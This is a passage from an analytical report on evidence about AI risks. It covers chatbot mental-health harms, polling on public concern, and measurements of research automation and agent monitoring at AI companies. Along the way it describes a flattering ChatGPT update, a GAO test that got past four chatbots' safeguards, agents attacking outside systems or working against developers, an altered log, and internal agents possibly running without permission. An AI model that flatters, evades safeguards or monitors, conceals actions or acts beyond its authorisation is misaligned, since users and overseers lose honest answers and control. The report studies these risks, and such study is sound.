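Concern about the mental health of chatbot users began with individual news stories and ended in legislation, which makes it a good test of what wide use can reveal. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October.

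In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good. That summer, newspapers described people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots that encouraged them. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. At about the same time, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

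These were all individual cases, and nobody outside the companies could tell how common they were. OpenAI published the first figures in October 2025, estimating that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

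The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in any given year, so many such people would use a product this popular even if it only helped them. To learn whether chatbots make suicidal thoughts worse, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use them. OpenAI produced the estimates by classifying private conversations, so outsiders could not repeat the work. The public had known of individual cases for two and a half years before it learned anything about how common they were, and it then had to trust the company's estimates. The most important evidence about a product can stay with its developer even when the product is used all over the world.

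The response was nevertheless quite fast. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, demanded information from seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In October California passed a law, effective January 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. In November seven more lawsuits were filed against OpenAI, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties to it, agreed to settle the Florida case, less than two years after the boy's death.

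Rules written for AI accidents would have helped little here. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note that a separate California law on the most advanced models focuses on single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Psychological harm to chatbot users has no single incident to report. Gomez and colleagues call it a "standing condition", a continuing harm spread thinly over a large population. When they ran ten cases through their own system for deciding which incidents need an international response, this harm qualified only because the system lets officials group related cases.

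They suggest copying banks, which always expect some fraud and act when losses rise above a set level. Regulators would watch for an unusual change in the rate of harm instead of waiting for an event. Companies would need to count the same things, which they do not do now. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could leave users less able to think or act for themselves. Anthropic found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 of the interactions it examined, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

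### A test without the developers' consent

Outsiders can test a widely used product themselves without waiting for the company's figures. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether they would help plan a violent attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests. The investigators tested two of the chatbots on a scenario in which the attack was meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two on a scenario in which it was meant to cause economic damage.

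GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots gave information that could assist an attacker, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO was concerned that the chatbots could assemble existing information into a plan within hours, where a person might need weeks or months. GAO checked the results with experts and withheld the prompts and the methods of bypassing the safeguards.

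The companies made some fair objections. Anthropic said GAO had not measured how much a chatbot adds to what someone could find without one. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO called such a comparison useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI complained that GAO had not always separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere.

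All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, though GAO did not verify this. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models.

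These objections limit what the test can prove about the danger of an attack, but they do much less to weaken the finding that people with ordinary accounts could get past the safeguards on four leading products. No company had to agree to the test, choose the testers or approve the results, and other investigators could soon run a similar test.

Such a test is still slow. The report is dated 16 October, at least four months after the end of spring, and was released a month later. Such a test also covers only products on sale, which in spring 2026 did not include Claude Mythos. The investigators could not see inside the companies. When two platforms deleted parts of the investigators' chat histories, GAO could not establish whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

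The report contains no recommendations because GAO normally addresses those to government agencies, and this report examined private products. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, planned an early hearing on AI's risks to homeland security and infrastructure.

### Whether everyday harm is evidence about extreme harm

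The flattering version of ChatGPT is probably the best evidence that people can learn about catastrophic failures from ordinary ones. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, and it learned to win approval at the expense of honest answers. Researchers who fear a loss of control expect developers of much stronger systems to make the same kind of mistake, by rewarding behavior that is close to what they want but not quite the same. The episode showed that a leading company could make this mistake and miss it before release. The GAO tests support a narrower conclusion, that if an investigator with an ordinary account can get past a safeguard within a day, a developer should not rely on that safeguard alone to contain a more dangerous ability.

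The comparison is limited because a scheming system would hide its behavior, whereas a chatbot that flatters a lonely user leaves a transcript that a parent or a court can read. Counting visible failures is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a system conceals one.

The harms that are easiest to count can be a poor guide to other risks. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The company had been watching its rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, which had been falling. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken this for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, which have different causes and need different precautions. A government could make the same mistake if it judged the safety of AI by employment and complaints about chatbots.

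Methods for ranking incidents may give too little weight to loss of control. Gomez and colleagues gave psychological harm the highest of three ratings. A case of an autonomous agent working against its developers' intentions received the middle rating, "alert", and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin received the lowest. These ratings are reasonable if the purpose is to respond to harm that has already occurred and crossed borders, but they put the case most relevant to loss of control below psychological harm, which doesn't threaten anyone's control of AI. The six phases proposed by Abraham and colleagues have a similar weakness. A full loss of control over AI would fall into the first phase, which is for harms with no recorded cases, and they warn that the lack of cases is only an absence of evidence. If the first case were irreversible, it would be too late to respond in a later phase.

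Training schemes for young workers and age checks for teenagers could therefore both succeed while AI companies kept giving more of their research to agents. Some of these agents attacked outside systems during tests in 2026.

Public concern can also spread from one danger to another, as it did when alarm over thalidomide helped pass a drug law that had begun as a campaign about prices. Lawsuits are one way this could happen with AI. A court can order a company to hand over test results and internal messages, which may show how it weighs safety against an early launch in general, not only for teenagers. But someone has to bring the case, usually a harmed customer, and no one outside the fictional laboratory would have had grounds to sue over an altered log.

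## Surveys and interviews on public alarm and expert expectation

Erdil and Barnett expected voters to become more alarmed as AI took over ordinary jobs. Repeated opinion polls are the most direct check on that so far, and they also give a rough idea of how Americans reacted to the AI incidents of summer 2026.

### Concern as the products spread

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) divides the answers by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

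| More concerned than excited | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as chatbots became popular, but has hardly changed since, even though more people have started using AI tools. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Over much the same period, Pew's figure for concern went from 51% to 52%.

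Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans, with most of the change among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Both parties had access to the same products and news, so party politics probably explains more of this split than any new evidence about AI.

Pew's question can also miss a change in intensity, because someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times. Questions about particular harms have shown clearer increases. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period, according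 to Quinnipiac University (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also describes attitudes worsening, after two years of improvement. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Fear of job loss has grown even though payrolls show no broad job loss. It has grown fastest among young people, whose employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of U.S. adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. Among all U.S. adults, the share rose from 64% to 71%. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) also found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

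It is unclear whether using AI makes people more or less worried. In a poll of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34% of heavy users, 47% of light users and 46% of non-users viewed AI negatively. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Age complicates the matter, because Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, yet in Annenberg's poll the youngest adults were much more negative than the oldest.

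### Before and after the July attack

Pew finished its interviews shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so its 2026 figure cannot include any reaction to the attack. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll comes closer to measuring that reaction, since its interviews took place on 21–26 August, according to the university's *Over Two-thirds of Americans Disapprove of President Trump's Handling of Iran War* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported in November that 23% of Americans in the poll thought President Trump had handled AI well and 57% thought he had handled it poorly. The article set these figures beside his September remark that fears about AI were a hoax, but the interviews took place before he made it.

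The August poll had 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. When the university asked the same question in March, 25% said "well" and 50% said "not well". The change in "well" is too small to mean anything. The rise in "not well" is probably real, since the margin for a difference between two such polls is about 5 points. All of that rise came from the harshest answer, "not well at all", which went from 36% to 43%.

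Trump's overall approval was only 32%, but his general unpopularity doesn't seem to explain the whole increase in his negative ratings on AI. Those rose by 7 points, compared with 5 on Iran, 4 on inflation and 2 on jobs, while his negative ratings on immigration fell slightly. The July attack and five months of argument about data centres may each have contributed. People who disapprove of a president's record on AI don't necessarily want stricter rules.

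Polls show no jump in the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. Three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said so in response to a similar question, which implies roughly two thirds overall. In October, after the incidents and calls for a slowdown from several heads of AI companies, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The pollsters used different samples and wording, so these figures do not show a decline. But if public opinion had changed dramatically over the summer, the October figure should have been noticeably higher.

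In the polls, concern rose sharply when chatbots arrived, then stayed high while people became more pessimistic about jobs. This pattern fits neither a steady rise as products spread nor a sudden rise after the incidents. The incidents may have strengthened the views of people who were already worried. A better test would need the same pollster to survey the same people just before and just after an incident, which is hard to arrange unless the pollster is already running a survey when the incident occurs.

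### Worry and votes

People can worry about AI and still care more about other issues when they vote. In June 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of sixteen. Only 1% chose AI and another 3% ranked it second, while 29% ranked the cost of living first and 17% ranked it second. Even in UMass's August poll, 20% of respondents had no opinion on how Trump had handled AI, compared with at most 7% for any other issue.

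This seems not to have changed much by the November elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. Yet AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both findings can be true because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue.

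Most voters opposed having a data centre in their community, partly because of its effects on the environment and local resources. They could picture the consequences of a proposed building without understanding AI. Companies would probably also need data centres if automated research came before general agents, so the public might still pay some attention to AI even if the best models were never sold. But opposing a data centre is an imprecise way to respond to what happens inside it, and the developer could build elsewhere.

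More speculative dangers do worry people. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. In it, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. The July attack may have helped put hacking first, but people worried about hackers long before AI agents existed.

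A third of the public sees a high risk of extinction, yet few of them treat AI as the country's biggest issue, perhaps because they think that the danger is remote or that voting won't affect it. When the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. But in the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should give high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Politicians who proposed controls on advanced AI would probably meet little public hostility, but they have little reason to expect that voters would punish them for doing nothing.

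### Experiments on what changes people's minds

Unlike polls, survey experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of other events in the same months, because researchers randomly choose who reads the warning. Most existing experiments concern jobs, and their results give reason to doubt that a clear warning will produce a clear demand for action.

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI capable of threatening jobs to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who expected the technology within two years were not significantly more alarmed than people who expected it decades later. If this holds for other dangers, telling the public that little time is left may not make people act faster.

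Information about job loss can change what people want from government, though not always in the same direction. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that telling American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation changed how much taxation and how many government handouts they wanted. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information made people less worried, but it moved their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before. A government report on AI and jobs could therefore leave a country as divided as before, or more divided.

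Direct experience may not alarm people either. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age British adults used generative AI. Those who used it felt at no greater risk and liked the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. This counts against the argument that early general agents give visible warning. People who try a product mostly learn that it works. They may want a better safety net afterwards, but they don't learn from using it that a stronger system might escape its developers' control.

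*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive account of AI's effects on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. Environmental effects are a very different concern from loss of control, but the result suggests that a company's reassurance after a laboratory accident could weaken the demand for rules.

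None of these experiments compares a failure of a widely used agent with a failure inside a laboratory. Two registered trials address related questions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which a Cornell ethics office approved in June 2026, has a planned sample of 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* will test how different types of information about AI affect people's beliefs, and will measure support for government regulation and global cooperation.

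Researchers could test this directly by telling four groups that an agent had deleted a hospital's records and hidden what it had done. The damage would be the same in all four accounts, but in two the hospital had bought the agent as an ordinary product, and in the other two the agent had been doing AI research for its developer and had broken into the hospital's computers. Within each pair, one group would hear about the event from the developer and the other from independent investigators. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, and further groups could read about redundancies or an expert's warning that AI was taking over AI research. The researchers would then ask separately about consumer protection, help for workers, and powers to inspect or halt research inside AI companies. They would also ask people to rank AI among other issues, and repeat the questions a month later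 to see whether any effect had lasted.

The experiment would have to be large. If a share *p* of the unrelated-reading group supports a policy, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2.8 ÷ *d*)²

people. With *p* at 50%, groups of 250 can reliably detect a difference of about 12.5 points. A difference of 5 points, still large enough to matter in politics, needs nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 7,800 for the basic five.

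Even then, the experiment would measure only how people react once they have heard the news. A more alarming sign could still change public opinion less if fewer people hear about it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a laboratory accident raises support for inspections by 10 points among people who read about it, but only a fifth of the public does. Overall support then rises by 2 points. A product failure that raises support by only 4 points among people who read about it, but reaches four fifths of the public, raises overall support by 3.2 points.

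### What 25 researchers expected

Experts have tended to be more optimistic about AI than the public. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years. But in the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only six mentioned the loss of jobs or of human relevance, the kind of harm that dominates the polls.

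Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofit organisations. Field and colleagues call the participants leading researchers, though five were doctoral students. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through personal connections and other participants' recommendations. All three methods favour people who had already thought about automated research, who are probably more likely than most to take it seriously. Field and colleagues tried to include sceptics, and two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

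Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Everyone at a company reported regular discussions of the subject at work, whereas one academic said that raising it could get a researcher labelled a crackpot. Company researchers had watched models overcome supposed limits and thought that academics were out of touch. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress and that people who expect automation tend to seek jobs there. Both explanations could be right. A minister who took advice only from the companies would hear a different forecast from one who consulted only universities, even if neither group withheld information.

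The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, but in the results section only ten clearly did. The larger number may include people who expected a mixture of release and secrecy, although the paper does not explain the difference. Field's team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, and the first author alone developed the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the transcripts the same way.

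The participants disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One objection was that a limit precise enough to measure, such as a test score, may have little to do with the actual danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit could block useful work if set too early or be pointless if set too late.

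Their near-agreement on transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, is weaker than a consensus on policy. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and a person can want both. Agreeing on reporting is also easier than agreeing on what a government should do when a report is alarming.

Interviews can uncover disagreements that a questionnaire might miss, but 25 interviews are too few to show how common a view is. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected more internal use. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 48% to 83%. The uncertainty is much greater than that because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Depending on their views, anywhere from 9% to 96% of those invited could expect more internal use. The interviews also took place nearly a year before the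 July attack, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

The answers about evidence may be the most useful for judging warnings. Twenty-two participants discussed milestones that would show AI research speeding up. Coding ability came up most often, and several mentioned the length of task that an agent can complete, which outsiders can test once a model is public. One researcher at a nonprofit thought that a system training a modest model entirely by itself would be a very clear sign, even if it succeeded only occasionally. But the researcher thought it would be most useful to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers at the leading companies, which outsiders cannot do without the companies' help.

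## Measurements of research automation inside AI companies

In August 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organization, attempt that measurement. They spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and on 5 November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. By then the company had published several figures of its own, which measure quite different things. The best-known one gives very little information about speed.

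### Code, hours and hiring

That figure, the share of code that Claude writes, was over 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It counts only merged code, which is code that the company has accepted into its shared codebase. An 80% share could mean that the company produces five times as much code as before, if its engineers still write as much by hand, or that people write a fifth as much as they used to, if the total hasn't changed. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the total has grown, but Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that code per person has risen, so it clearly has.

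More code does not necessarily mean more progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate the speed of Anthropic's research from its code output. This kind of estimate starts with a limit on how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on code and half on everything else, and each advance needs both in fixed proportions. Even if code then took her no time at all, she could make at most twice as many advances, because everything else would still take as long. If her code output much more than doubles, some of the extra code is probably adding little, or she has found ways to use code in place of thought, such as testing twenty ideas instead of choosing one carefully. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

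The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is now the constraint inside the company. Wilmers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. That ratio may overstate the agents' activity, because Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of a session waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents are active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

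The share of beginners among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today. Toner and colleagues had proposed hiring as a sign of research automation but warned that it could be a late one, since agents might take over much of the work before a company changed whom it recruited.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and agents did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude graded the level of automation.

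The grades come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work had reached AL5.

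The index counts tasks that have crossed a threshold, so its rise from 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much the work has accelerated. For example, if 25 out of 100 tasks were just below the threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could lift all of them over it by August. The index would rise by 25 points although most of the work had hardly changed. The index could also stay flat while Claude got much better at tasks well below the threshold. The graders come from the same family of models as the ones they grade, which is another reason for outsiders to want to check a sample. The index is still a useful measure of how much Anthropic delegates, which matters for control even if research is no faster.

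Anthropic released figures on supervision at the same time. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before an agent takes it, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system, which reviews the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people. The monitors might well flag an altered log like the one in the fictional laboratory, but a person would probably see it only if the software ranked it among the week's fifty most urgent cases.

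The company also disclosed that safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but the company dropped that part of the review before METR reached any conclusions, according to the website Globaia.

### The twofold threshold

None of these figures measures the pace of progress directly, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold for pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes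 this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might have a smaller effect on progress.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The estimates below do not all use the same models or baseline.

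| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| Private version of that report, by METR's calculation | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR in November, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
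| METR with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR with models from all developers | 1.4 |

A threshold of 2 is hard to apply here because METR's central estimate is just below it and the interval extends well above and below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not.

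Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two more of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

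METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic's staff give a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both numbers could be right. If AI makes people *s* times as fast at a share *a* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, then

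speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a* ÷ *s*)

If *s* is 12, the work as a whole goes twice as fast when AI helps with about 55% of it. But people are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust polls. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

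The November assessment is much stronger evidence than a staff survey, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. The worry is reasonable, but also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

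### How late the finding came

METR dates the faster trend to October 2025, so the public got an independent estimate about thirteen months after the trend began. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in two years. Earlier clues, including Anthropic's August report, conflicted with Epoch AI's public tests, as Fist and colleagues had pointed out.

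Unreleased models seem to explain much of that conflict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that someone looking only at public models could defend the view that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic had not released the three newest models in METR's data, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks the acceleration is visible only when these models are included.

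In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged from test scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. That was a sensible reading of the evidence public in May 2026. Specialists also underestimated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

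The company itself was also slow to notice, so secrecy was only part of the cause of the delay. In October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it amended the warning to admit that this had already happened. Even an inspector with full access would have seen the new trend late, because test scores are available only after researchers have done the work and trained the model.

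On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the twofold threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Using forecasts is sensible if scores would come too late, but forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Anthropic had also made no separate announcement in its newsroom, according to Zinner, so a minister who followed the company's safety pages could have missed the claim.

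Anthropic's policy calls for several measures at this threshold, including keeping a record of all critical development activity and using AI to search it for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to taking those alone.

### OpenAI's research intern

METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities and direct the work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a report by Help Net Security, noted that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

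The technology writer Ramez Naam thought the announcement was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other data. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* he interpreted the company's results on its own real research tasks as showing little improvement. If he is right, the models had become more useful as assistants without getting much better at the problems OpenAI's researchers face. Cunningham and co-authors estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining.

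METR's later finding is consistent with that estimate. A company whose agents double its speed can still need ever larger budgets to keep up the pace as new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's data show that AI is contributing to research, but not that the process could continue without more chips and staff.

### METR's review of four companies

An earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered more of the industry. It examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote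 a public report that the companies had no right to approve. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation robust against efforts to stop it.

The review's main advantage over testing at release is that it was not tied to a product launch, so it could cover models that customers had never used. METR's *Featured Research* dates the public report to 19 May, nine weeks after the period it describes.

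METR had to make concessions to get this access. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with alarming results could easily have kept them out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think important. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so a minister could learn from the report that the industry had a problem, but not which company needed attention first.

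METR discloses all of this and acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The concessions were probably worth making, since METR might otherwise have had no access. But an evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, and that reason becomes stronger as the findings get worse. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026.

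### The limits of time horizons

METR's best-known measure needs much less cooperation from companies once a model is public. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simplified version of the curve is

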